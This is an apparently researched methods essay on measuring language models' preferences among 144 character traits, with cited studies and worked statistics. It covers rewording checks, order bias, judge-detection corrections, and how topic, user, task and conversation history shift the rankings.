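The rest of the template can vary too, for example in how it describes the coming conversation. But every version has to tell the model not to reveal its choice. Otherwise the model may name its trait, and the judge would then be going by that statement instead of by how the model responds.

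Rewording a questionnaire item can easily change its meaning. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, rewrote each personality questionnaire in ten ways. For the item "I have a vivid imagination", one rewrite is about daydreaming and another is about thinking in images rather than words. A person can have a vivid imagination and rarely daydream. A model may understand all of these items and answer them differently for that reason, but the difference still counts as instability.

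Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, took more care to keep the rewordings equivalent. They had GPT-5 rephrase the items of three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, and two researchers then adjusted the rewordings by hand. They also gave both versions to 150 people in the United States. People don't answer two versions identically either, so their consistency shows how much a fair rewording can change answers.

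For a single template, a tester can check the paraphrases with less work. People, or a second model that didn't write the paraphrases, read two versions side by side and try to describe someone who could honestly choose *patient* under one and *bold* under the other. If they can, the versions differ in meaning. The tester should settle on the set of paraphrases before collecting any data, because afterwards it is tempting to reject a version that gave a different result as not a true paraphrase.

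Reversed questions need separate treatment. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) has models compare entities such as cities, using six templates and both orders, for twelve prompts per pair. It analyzes rephrasings of "Which city is larger?" separately from the switch to "Which city is smaller?". Neither change should affect the implied order of the cities when the question is factual. With traits, ranking by what a model would least like to adopt may not give the reverse of ranking by what it would most like to adopt, so a reversed question shouldn't be counted as a paraphrase. It can still serve as a control, as explained below.

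### Running every version in both orders

A new wording can change how strongly a model leans towards Choice 1. If the tester doesn't balance the order of the traits within each wording, a change in that lean will look like a change in preference.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses one of the most thorough designs available. Open-weight models chose between every pair of items, in both orders, under several rewordings, and with random identifiers for the options. The items were city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. Random identifiers are worth copying because a label such as "Choice 1" may itself suggest a first choice.

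With 144 traits, that design is expensive. There are 10,296 pairs, so testing each one in two orders and five versions takes 102,960 trials for one model, slightly more than Krishna and colleagues ran for ten models together. A tester with less money can sample a few thousand pairs once, attach a user's message to each, and run the same set through every version in both orders.

With balanced orders, the tester can also estimate the size of the lean. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports large position biases in several models that chose between two tasks. The order was random on each trial, and the published Elo scores have the bias factored out. In the notation used so far, this means adding one number, h, to the formula for a match:

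P(A wins when listed first) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A − h) / 400))

When h is 200, the model picks the first of two equally attractive traits 76% of the time. The tester should estimate h separately for each version, because a large difference would show that the wording affects how much the order matters. The correction treats position as a fixed bonus, so it can't undo the way scores bunch together when a model sometimes ignores the traits and picks the first one.

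### What the agreement should be compared with

Suppose two runs with the same wording correlate at 0.80 and two runs with different wordings correlate at 0.68. Random noise then makes up about 20% of the variance in a run's scores, and wording makes up about 12%, the difference between the two correlations. Comparing 0.68 with 1 instead of 0.80 would count the noise as an effect of wording and suggest that a third of the ranking depends on phrasing.

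The comparison rerun has to hold fixed whatever the versions share. If all versions use the same pairs and messages, the rerun of the original template should use them too. A rerun that draws new ones contains more noise, so it agrees less with the original and makes the effect of wording look smaller than it is.

Five runs are better divided among five wordings than used on one. With the variances above, differences between traits that hold across wordings account for 81% of the variance in an average of five runs in one wording, and 91% if each run uses a different wording. A tester who can do only one run can pick a wording at random for each trial.

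High agreement across wordings isn't always a good sign. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on paraphrased exam-style questions, which have right answers. Most models changed some answers when the phrasing changed. A few were highly consistent, but these often had low accuracy. Trait rankings could have a similar problem. A model that ignores the instruction and writes every reply in its usual style would show almost perfect agreement across wordings, so the tester also needs evidence that the instruction changes the replies.

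### The three conditions in Open Character Training

When Maiya and colleagues repeated their test to check stability, they changed only whether the model was to choose the trait it "would most like to adopt", the one that "feels most like you", or one "randomly". These are three different questions. A short-tempered person who wishes they were calmer could, without contradiction, most like to adopt *patient* and say that *impatient* feels more like them. Choosing the trait that "feels most like you" requires the model to describe itself, which brings back some of the problems with questionnaires, even though the model acts out its answer instead of stating it. Choosing "randomly" requires it to set preferences aside. Disagreement among the three rankings therefore wouldn't show that wording agreement is poor. Jee and Shaw saw a similar gap when they asked models which film they would recommend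 instead of which they preferred.

The appendix on revealed preferences contains the full prompt and a set of charts for each of the nine combinations of model and condition. The charts show which traits rose and fell most when training targeted the *flourishing*, *loving* and *misalignment* constitutions, so a reader can check whether the same traits move under each condition. The charts don't give the rankings themselves, and neither the main text nor the appendix reports a correlation between conditions.

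Agreement among the charts would be fairly weak evidence, because they show only extremes and a strong training effect will probably appear however the tester phrases the question. Small movements mean little, because with 25,000 trials each before and after training, noise alone would lift the five biggest risers by about 50 to 70 points.

Before training, Gemma 3 4B's top trait under "would most like to adopt" was *anxious*. The model may favour this trait in some sense, or the trait may rank first because a few worried phrases and an apology are enough to make a reply sound anxious, and a judge will rarely miss them. The trait's rank under "randomly" would help decide between these explanations, but Maiya and colleagues don't report it.

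### Controls for traits that are easy to act or to spot

A trait wins only if the model chooses it, the reply expresses it, and the judge recognizes it. When the question asks the model to choose "randomly", the model has no reason to favor either trait, so one that still wins often may simply be easier to express or detect than its opponents. Subtracting a trait's score under "randomly" from its score under "would most like to adopt" gives a rough estimate of preference. If *verbose* scores 1150 under "would most like to adopt" and 1130 under "randomly", nearly all of its lead comes from something other than preference, whereas if *patient* scores 1150 and 1000, its lead probably reflects a preference.

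Telling the model to choose randomly doesn't give it a source of randomness, so it may choose the trait it would have picked anyway. The subtraction then removes some of the preference along with everything else. If a trait wins under "would most like to adopt" but not under "randomly", that is good evidence of a preference. A trait that wins under both could be easy, or it could be a favourite that the model picks even when told to choose randomly.

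The tester's program can toss the coin instead. It tells the model which of the two traits to adopt, and the judge, who sees both names as usual, says which one the reply shows. Let d(A) be the share of replies that the judge labels A when the program assigned A, and d(B) the same for B. If the model really chooses A with probability q, the recorded share of wins for A is

w = q × d(A) + (1 − q) × (1 − d(B))

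and therefore

q = (w − 1 + d(B)) / (d(A) + d(B) − 1)

If the judge recognizes *poetic* 95% of the time and *methodical* 70% of the time, a model with no preference between them would appear to choose *poetic* 62.5% of the time. The resulting lead of 89 Elo points would come entirely from how well the model expresses each trait and how well the judge detects it. Few testers could estimate these rates for all 10,296 pairs, but a few hundred replies written with assigned traits would show which traits the judge tends to miss. The correction also assumes that a model expresses a trait equally well whether it is assigned the trait or chooses it.

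The reversed question offers another control. If a trait's score is the sum of a preference and an ease of winning, then asking for the trait the model would *least* like to adopt changes the sign of the preference and leaves the ease alone:

preference = (score under "most like" − score under "least like") / 2

ease = (score under "most like" + score under "least like") / 2 − average score

If *patient* scores 1150 and 850, it has a preference of 150 and an ease of 0. If *verbose* scores 1150 and 1130, it has a preference of 10 and an ease of 140. This estimate has half the standard error of the one made by subtracting the "randomly" scores, and the model doesn't have to behave randomly. But the model does have to act out traits it dislikes, and one trained to be polite may act out *arrogant* so mildly that the judge could miss it.

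If the rankings under "would most like to adopt" and "randomly" agree as closely as two reruns do, the choice of condition probably had no effect. In that case, the test is probably measuring the model's usual manner and the judge's tendencies.

### Changes that look like rewording but alter more

Replacing a trait name with a synonym changes one of the things being ranked, while a new template changes only the question about them. For example, *blunt* is less flattering than *direct*, and *cool* could mean calm, fashionable or unfriendly. The 144 traits already include near-synonyms, which we can use to test how much this matters. If *methodical* and *systematic*, or *direct* and *straightforward*, rank further apart than noise would explain, the ranking depends partly on which words are used to name the traits.

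#### The format of the answer

A tester could do without a judge by asking the model to return only "1" or "2" instead of a reply in character. The test would then measure the trait the model says it chooses instead of the one it shows in a reply, and the two can differ for reasons unrelated to phrasing.

A small 2026 experiment shows how answer format can affect models' choices between tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs from a list of twelve tasks. Ten came from Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4 and ranged from designing a whimsical sea creature to planning a pandemic. The other two were to do nothing and to do anything the model liked. In one format, the models answered in free text of up to 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 nano identified the choice. In the other, they had to return one of the options as structured output. The experimenter used five templates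 per comparison and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, with the score for "do nothing" set to zero.

Both models rated the same tasks above doing nothing in both formats. The sizes of the ratings differed a good deal, and for some tasks the confidence intervals for the two formats didn't overlap. This is partly because the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, which left few comparisons for rating those tasks. The experimenter also suggests that free text gave the models room to reason before choosing. The experimenter pooled the five templates, so the results show an effect of format but can't show an effect of wording.

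*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) reports a similar mixture of stability and change for GPT-5.4. The model played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either picked one of three ways of managing its displayed emotions or rated each from 1 to 5. Every statistically significant link between a character's personality and a strategy had the same direction in both formats. For example, highly conscientious characters expressed genuine emotion less (a correlation of −0.52 with ratings). Likes and dislikes seem to hold up better across formats than the exact distances between scores. This is a problem for a trait ranking, because the order of 144 closely spaced scores depends on those distances.

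#### A "no preference" option

Forced choices hide indifference, and *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much by giving 24 models two extra answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, both by choosing between two values in the abstract (the stated setting) and by choosing between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas (the revealed setting). Choosing an action counted as choosing the values behind it. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the answers.

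In the stated setting, between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. The extra options also changed how well a model's stated ranking of values matched its revealed one:

| Stated setting | Revealed setting | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Four options | Two options | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
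| Four options | Four options | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to dropping neutral answers before ranking, which left only the stronger stated preferences. These matched behaviour better. When the models could be neutral in the dilemmas too, too few decisive answers were left to rank the values. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and linking them all in one ranking takes at least 15 decisive comparisons. If each pair comes up once, a model that is neutral on 90% of them gives only 12 decisive answers.

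The format also changed a conclusion about capability. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models had better agreement between stated and revealed values only in the mixed design (correlation 0.58, p = 0.02). The correlation was −0.20 with two options everywhere and −0.04 with four options everywhere, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

Researchers disagree about what a neutral answer means. Jee and Shaw argue that training teaches models to hedge about value judgements, and that a forced choice reveals an underlying preference. Mahajan and colleagues argue that forcing a choice can create a preference where there was none. Both could be right about different pairs, and rewording the question helps to distinguish hidden preferences from indifference. A real preference should produce the same forced choice in both orders and under every paraphrase,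 while an indifferent model's choice should depend on the order, the phrasing or chance.

A "no preference" option is hard to add to the trait-choice test because the model never states which trait it chose. A model with no preference still writes a reply, and the judge still has to name one of the two traits. A simpler change is to let the judge answer "neither" and to report how often that happens for each trait. This won't distinguish having no preference from expressing the chosen trait weakly, but it stops a reply that shows neither trait from counting as a full win for one of them.

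### Are forced choices less sensitive to wording?

In a questionnaire study by Jung and colleagues, most of the 17 models were about as consistent across the two sets of items as people were. The exceptions were all on the racism scale, where Gemma 3 1B and 4B fell below the human range in all five runs, Llama 3.1 8B in three, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, in one. The human standard may be a little high, since participants saw both versions in one session and could remember their answers.

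Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% on the sexism scale. By contrast, most models kept at least 75% when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon. That change hardly affects the meaning, and the models ran at their default temperatures, so some of the changed answers are probably due to sampling noise. All three models that Maiya and colleagues trained are among those with weak results, so their trait rankings need balanced option orders and a rewording check more than most.

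Ma and colleagues found larger effects, though their rewrites were looser. Across rewordings of a 50-item questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B's scores on a scale of 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 18.1 points for neuroticism and 5.9 for agreeableness. Llama 3 8B's standard deviations ranged from 5.1 to 10.4 across the five traits. They don't compare these results with reruns of the same wording, so some of the spread may be noise.

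*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) provides the best evidence that comparisons resist pressure from the prompt. Nine models played 50 invented personas and answered a personality questionnaire twice, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress significantly shifted scores for all 45 combinations of model and trait when the models rated 60 statements one at a time, but for only 4 when they compared the same statements in 30 pairs. The pairs recovered the personas' intended profiles somewhat less well, perhaps partly because there were half as many answers.

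This result doesn't transfer directly to trait rankings. The study tested resistance to faking rather than to paraphrase, since an instruction to make a good impression changes the question. The protection also depends on how the statements are paired. Okada and colleagues paired statements that differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale of social desirability. The trait-choice test pairs adjectives at random, so it will often produce pairs like *arrogant* and *gentle*, where desirability alone could decide the choice. A tester can fit a second ranking using only pairs of about equally desirable traits and see which traits keep their positions. Okada and colleagues also cite a finding that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature than rating scales are, but temperature affects sampling and has little to do with wording.

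Forced choices should be steadier than ratings in one respect. A phrasing that makes a model more agreeable raises its ratings of every statement, but in a comparison it raises both options, so the effect cancels. This doesn't help when a phrasing favours one kind of trait. "Adopt", for instance, may suit words for a tone of voice, such as *playful*, better than words for a lasting quality, such as *wise*. Even a slight effect of wording can also reverse the order of closely matched traits. Jee and Shaw's film rankings agreed across near-identical questions about as well as across reruns, which is encouraging, but the test was simpler. The claim that forced choices are less sensitive to wording is plausible but untested, because no one has yet given the same models the same paraphrases in both formats.

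## Changing the topic of the user's message

Neither of the two studies that used the 144 traits reports a ranking by topic, but topics still affect their results. Maiya and colleagues drew users' messages at random, so a model might be offered *playful* with a request for a limerick in one trial and with a broken Python script in the next. It is more likely to choose *playful* when the user wants a limerick.

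Suppose that *playful* wins 70% of its trials on creative requests and 20% on coding requests. If the program draws both kinds equally often, *playful* wins 45% overall, and the difference between topics accounts for about a quarter of the variance in its results. A tester who doesn't record the topic will mistake this variance for noise. Running more trials reduces the noise, but the score then settles on an average that depends on the mix of topics.

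| Mix of messages | Share of trials *playful* wins | Elo points from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% creative, 50% coding | 45% | −35 |
| 30% creative, 70% coding | 35% | −108 |
| 90% creative, 10% coding | 65% | +108 |

The model behaves identically in all three rows. An auditor who ranked the traits on one mix before training and another afterwards could report a change of more than 200 points that the training did not cause.

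### What a random draw contains

WildChat, the source of the messages in the Maiya study, is close to the last row of the table. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations for *WildChat* between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to chatbots that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, they classified 61.9% of the opening messages as assistance with writing and creative writing, 13.6% as analysis and explanations of decisions, 6.7% as coding, 6.3% as factual questions and 6.1% as mathematics.

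A ranking based on random WildChat messages therefore mostly describes how a model handles writing requests. Of 25,000 trials, about 1,700 would involve code, or 23 per trait. A company whose assistant mainly writes software would learn little from such a ranking about the character its assistant shows customers.

Other collections have a different mix of topics. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat logs, compares WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million real conversations. WildChat has a more creative style overall and a cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has a cluster of conversations about chemistry. Two testers who use the same model, template and judge could therefore get different rankings if they take their user messages from different collections.

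### Running the test topic by topic

A better design sorts the messages by topic before the test begins. A classifier can do most of the sorting, but someone should check a sample by hand, because mistakes make topics look more alike than they are. If one message in ten is in the wrong topic group, the 50-point gap between the two win rates of *playful* shrinks to 40.

The program then runs the same pairs of traits, in both orders, within every topic. If each topic had its own random pairs, *playful* might be paired mostly with rarely chosen traits on creative requests and with often chosen ones on code, and the tester would mistake the difference in pairings for an effect of the topic.

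The report should give one ranking per topic and one overall ranking with stated weights. The weights can follow the developer's own traffic, or be equal if that traffic is unknown. The report should also state whether the tester averaged win rates or Elo scores. With an even mix of the two topics, averaging the win rates of *playful* puts it 35 Elo points below the average trait, but averaging its Elo scores (+147 and −241) puts it 47 points below.

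Each topic also needs a second set of messages. Twenty coding questions, reused hundreds of times, might favour *patient* because several of them come from frustrated beginners. If the ranking changes as much between two sets of coding questions as it does between coding and cookery questions, the tester has shown that the choice of messages affects the ranking but has no evidence that the topic does.

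#### What it costs

This design needs far more trials than either published study ran per ranking. Splitting 10,256 trials evenly over ten topics leaves 1,026 per topic, or about 14 comparisons per trait. The formula for an average trait then gives a standard error of about 92 Elo points. If the model's true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, each topic's ranking has a reliability of about 0.54, so the rankings for two topics would correlate at only about 0.54 even if the model behaved identically in both. Reducing the error for every topic back to 29 points would take ten times as many trials in total.

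The easiest way to reduce the standard error is to shorten the list of traits. With 24 traits, the same 1,026 trials give each trait about 85 comparisons and a standard error of 38 points. Keeping all 144 traits but using two broad topics instead of ten gives a standard error of 41 points.

An analyst could also sort the messages in Krishna and colleagues' released data by topic and pool the results from all ten models. That wouldn't produce a ranking by topic for any one model, but it might show which traits generally rise or fall with the topic across models.

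Sorting is useful even to a tester who only wants the overall ranking, because the program can then fix each topic's share of the trials instead of leaving it to chance. For *playful* on an even mix, fixing the shares lowers the standard error from 29 points to 25, the same gain as running a third more trials.

### Why a trait loses on a topic

A low score for *playful* on coding requests has at least three possible explanations. The model may prefer other traits when the user wants code. The topic may leave no room for playfulness, for example when the right answer is a single corrected line. Or the reply may be playful in a way the judge misses, such as a joke in a variable name.

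To find out which applies, the tester can tell the model which trait to show and measure how often the judge detects it on each topic. People should then read some of the same replies.

| Explanation | Does the judge detect the assigned trait? | Do people detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses differently | Yes | Yes |
| The topic leaves no room | No | No |
| The judge misses it | No | Yes |

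Detection rates can also be used to correct the win rates, with the formula given earlier for traits that are easy to spot. Suppose *playful* is compared with *methodical*, and the judge detects an assigned *playful* in 95% of replies to creative requests but only 40% of replies to coding requests. For *methodical*, the rates are 85% and 95% respectively. If the observed win rates for *playful* are 70% on creative requests and 20% on coding requests, the model actually chose it about 69% and 43% of the time. The gap between the topics falls from 50 points to 26, so about half of the observed gap came from differences in how the traits were expressed and detected.

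On coding requests, the correction divides by 0.40 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.35, which makes the random error almost three times as large. If the two detection rates for a topic add up to about 1, the judge's verdicts on that topic contain almost no information about the model's choice, and the tester should leave the pair out.

When neither the judge nor people can detect a trait, the cause may still be the model rather than the topic. Maiya and colleagues show several replies to a user who asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama 3.1 8B answers "I can't help with that", which shows no discernible character. After training, the model still refuses, but the caring version gently suggests healthier approaches and the sarcastic version jokes about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. Replies on this topic can therefore show both traits, even though the original model's reply showed neither. Asking a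 person or a stronger model to write a *playful* reply to the same message would show whether that trait is possible there too.

Refusals probably affect many trials that use WildChat. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic filters over the conversations, and 10.5% of users' turns were flagged as toxic by at least one filter. Most of the flagged turns were sexual.

No published study reports detection rates by topic for the 144 traits. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Beyond Static Personas*. They instructed Llama 3 8B to show either the high or the low end of each Big Five personality trait, and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5. They then reversed the low-end ratings and added them to the high-end ratings, so a score of 10 means perfect expression and a score of 6 means GPT-4o rated the replies no differently under opposite instructions. On one set of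 questions, a simple prompt scored 9.72 for agreeableness but only 6.31 for openness. A different prompting method raised openness to 9.21 with the same questions and judge.

The questions therefore allowed answers that showed openness, and the judge could recognize it, but the simple prompt didn't get the model to show it. This matters for the trait-choice test because that test gives the model only one word per trait. Wei and colleagues don't break these scores down by topic, and their own benchmark has only three questions per topic for each personality trait.

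### Evidence on personality and persona

Wei and colleagues also looked for effects of topic inside Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They sorted personality questions into 30 topics and searched for neurons that were active more often under one end of a trait than under the other. Which neurons they found, and how often those neurons were active, varied with the topic. In a compressed map of the activations, the most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart as different traits were.

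The model was told which traits to show, so we can't infer from this result which ones it would choose. The result may also overstate the role of topic. The map compares the neurons' raw activity, part of which could reflect the subject matter of the questions instead of personality. The 30 topics also give 435 pairwise distances, and the largest of so many will tend to be large.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how closely a model's internal activations resemble those of its usual assistant persona, which is broader than a single trait. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations with Qwen 3 32B in each of four domains. Qwen stayed within its normal range in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

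If the trait-choice test follows the same pattern, a random sample of WildChat messages would make a model look steadier than it is, because more than two thirds of them are about writing and coding. A tester who wants to know how the model's character varies should include messages about emotional problems and about the model itself, even though both are rare in WildChat. But the drift built up over whole conversations, so a test with one message per trial might not produce it.

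### Evidence on values

There is much more evidence on values than on traits because Anthropic has studied values in its own traffic. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Claude models to label the values that Claude expressed in 308,210 real conversations on subjective matters. It found 3,307 values, many of them tied to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately in relationship advice, "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events.

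These links could arise even if Claude's priorities stayed the same across topics, because a conversation about a marriage, for example, offers few occasions for historical accuracy. Huang and colleagues counted values as they came up, while a trait-choice test offers the same two traits on every topic. A change of preference is therefore easier to detect with the test, as long as the tester has measured how noticeable each trait is.

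Huang and colleagues also measured how much each value's frequency varied between tasks, dividing the standard deviation by the mean. Transparency varied least, at 1.23, followed by helpfulness at 1.30 and thoroughness at 1.42. Even for these three, the standard deviation was larger than the average frequency. They note that the most common values were also the most stable. This is probably partly because a rare value appears only a few times across many tasks, so chance has a larger effect on its relative variation.

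In July 2026 a follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, instead adjusted for topic, as well as for the task and the values the user expressed. It placed each of 309,815 conversations with three Claude models on four scales, such as warmth against rigour. On the scale from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.09 towards deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. These averages imply that differences between the models account for only about 3% of the variance between conversations on that scale.

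Because the study adjusted for topic, the other 97% comes mostly from differences between conversations on similar subjects and from errors in the labels. A tester therefore needs many different messages within each topic, or a few unusual ones could outweigh a real difference between two models. The Decoder, a news site, points out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels.

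The language of the message also affected Claude's choices, which leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Only 53% of the turns in WildChat are in English, so a tester who doesn't filter by language averages over languages as well as topics.

#### Whether one ranking predicts choices in new situations

Another way to study the effect of the situation is to fit a single ranking and test how well it predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. On the forum LessWrong, Tim reports doing this with 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other, taken from Anthropic's work on stress-testing models. For each model, he fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to 90% of the questions and used it to predict the model's choices on the rest. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o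 and 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%.

Low accuracy could mean that a model's priorities depend on the situation, that its preferences are weak, or that the result is noisy, since each value appears in only about 27 questions. High accuracy is more informative because it shows that one order of values can predict most of a model's choices across varied requests. But Tim split the questions at random, so the ones he predicted came from the same mix of requests as the ones he used for fitting. Leaving out a whole topic and predicting it from the others would be a harder test. The same analysis would also work for a trait ranking.

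*Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models answer a questionnaire about values after simulated conversations on different topics. It reports whether each model kept its own values in the same order (ipsative stability) and whether the characters the model was playing kept their order on each value (rank-order stability). Mixtral 8x7B scored high on ipsative stability but low on rank-order stability. Auditors need this distinction because trait rankings could behave the same way. Two models might each keep *warm* near the top on every topic, but which model is warmer could still change with the topic. That change is what matters to someone choosing between them.

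### Content that should make no difference

Two messages on the same topic can differ in ways unrelated to the request, such as the mood of an opening remark. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects moral judgements, rather than trait choices. They put a short, unrelated story before moral choices. The story was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, for example about a picnic or a foul smell. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1.

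For Llama 3.2 3B, an unpleasant story lowered the probability of the moral option by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in cases with a clear right answer. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. Across the four models, the largest drop relative to a neutral story was a little over 10 points, so most of Llama's drop seems to come from having any story in the prompt. GPT-4.1 was much steadier. In two other experiments, where the models judged other people's conduct, the stories had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4.1. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, while letting them reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

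Nobody has tried this with trait choices. The small open-weight models in the Maiya study would be a good place to start, since Gemma 3 4B is in both studies. A tester could run the same pairs and requests with no opening remark, a neutral one and an unhappy one. The comparison between the neutral and unhappy remarks matters most, because if *gentle* rises equally after both, the model is reacting to the extra text and not to the user's mood.

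## Changing the user, the task and the conversation so far

The user, the task and the earlier conversation can all vary while the topic stays the same. A request for help with a Python script can come from a nine-year-old or a senior engineer. The model may be answering in a chat window or reviewing a colleague's code, and the user may have spent the last ten messages thanking or insulting it. Neither published use of the 144 traits deliberately varied any of these. Maiya and colleagues tell the model to keep its chosen trait for the whole conversation, but their judge reads one reply to one message. Krishna and colleagues' trials also ended after a single reply.

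### Varying one thing at a time

As in a rewording check, the tester draws one set of matches, each consisting of two traits, the order in which they appear, and a user's message. The program then runs the whole set in a baseline version and in each changed version.

| What changes | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user | "I'm nine years old" or "I've been an accountant for thirty years" before the same question about tax | The description hints at another topic or simply makes the prompt longer |
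| The task | Explaining rent control in a chat, or writing a news article about it | The form of the text leaves no room for one of the traits |
| The conversation so far | Six friendly or six hostile messages before the same request | The earlier messages bring in a topic of their own |

Changing one thing at a time takes the fewest trials. With 24 traits, running all 276 pairs in both orders with five messages each takes 2,760 trials per version and gives an average trait a standard error of about 23 Elo points. A baseline plus two alternatives each for the user, the task and the conversation makes seven versions, or 19,320 trials. Combining every user with every task and every conversation makes 27 versions, or 74,520 trials. Only the larger design would reveal that a model is playful with children in friendly conversations but not otherwise.

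#### The user

The simplest way to change the user is to add a sentence before the request in which they describe themselves. The baseline then needs an uninformative opening sentence too, because Shaw and colleagues found that merely adding a story to a prompt could change a model's choices.

The judge should see the reply and the two trait names but not the description of the user. Otherwise it may answer *gentle* because gentleness suits a nine-year-old, whatever the reply is like. Hiding the description only partly solves this problem, since the user can often be inferred from the reply. Running the detection check with assigned traits separately for each kind of user shows whether the remaining clues skew the verdicts.

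There is little published evidence on how the user affects a model's choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model. According to the paper, choices between pairs of options shifted substantially with who asked and how, but the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about welfare. For a trait ranking, a tester would want to separate the effect of who asks from the effect of how they ask, because a change in the way of asking may just be a rewording.

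#### The task

When a model drafts a resignation letter for a user, the letter should sound like the user. If the judge labels it *blunt*, that trait's win may reflect how the user feels about the job rather than the assistant's own trait preferences. Tasks in which the model speaks for itself, such as tutoring or reviewing code, are easier to interpret. A tester who includes ghostwriting should report those results separately.

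#### The conversation so far

One experiment measures how earlier messages affect the model's choice of trait by having it choose after those messages. A second measures how long the choice lasts by having the model choose at the start and the judge read its replies at, say, turns 1, 6 and 12.

The standard template puts the instruction to choose in the system prompt, before anything else, so it suits only the second experiment. For the first experiment, the tester has to place the instruction after the earlier messages. The baseline needs the instruction in the same position, or the tester will confuse an effect of the conversation with an effect of moving the instruction.

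The tester must also decide who writes the assistant's side of the earlier conversation. A fixed script gives every model the same history, but each model must continue from replies it might never have written. If each model writes its own replies, the conversation is more realistic, but small early differences can grow, so two models may be in very different conversations by turn 12.

### When a context becomes a role

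A context such as "The user needs a script for a travel video" changes the assistant's situation without changing who is supposed to be speaking. An instruction such as "You are a travel vlogger who adores Brazil" gives the model another character to play. If the model then prefers Brazil, it has followed the instruction, so the answer isn't evidence that its preferences are unstable.

*PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to four language models and two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, which wrap a model in software for multi-step tasks. Each answered once with no situation described, then again with descriptions of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as a marriage or a divorce.

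Life events changed personality scores substantially. On a scale that goes up to 60 for each trait, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6 after a divorce. In Claude Sonnet 4, bad events lowered conscientiousness and agreeableness by more than 12 points and raised neuroticism by more than 14. The sizes of these changes are less certain than their directions, because a summary table lists Claude's average change coefficient for divorce as only 0.071, which is hard to reconcile with shifts of 12 points.

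A language model can't get divorced, so to answer, it has to simulate a person who has. Yu and colleagues encourage this by telling the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and mentioning that the place and the event might influence its reactions. They also show it its earlier scores, then ask it to retake the test "under this new situation". A model that follows instructions could easily treat this as a request to change its answers. The experiment probably measures, at least in part, how models predict people respond to a divorce.

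Directly assigning the model a role has an even larger effect. GPT-4o-mini's average score was 52.5 when Yu and colleagues told it to be highly extraverted and 20.9 when they told it to be not at all extraverted. That gap is about three times the drop after a divorce.

#### Consistent reruns in changed situations

Yu and colleagues also report intraclass correlations, which here measure how well reruns agree within one condition. These are the values for a single run:

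| System | Without a situation | In described situations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Averages of several runs were more reliable, at 0.91 to 0.99 without a situation and 0.85 to 0.98 with one. Yu and colleagues automatically repeated any assessment whose averaged value didn't exceed 0.8, so these figures could hardly have been much lower.

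Reruns can agree closely, as in the table, even when personality scores change between situations. AutoGen's conscientiousness was nearly 20 points lower in several places than without a situation, but its reruns within the described situations still agreed at 0.91 because each one reproduced the changed scores. To find out whether a ranking stays similar across contexts, a tester has to correlate rankings from different contexts and compare the result with the correlation between reruns.

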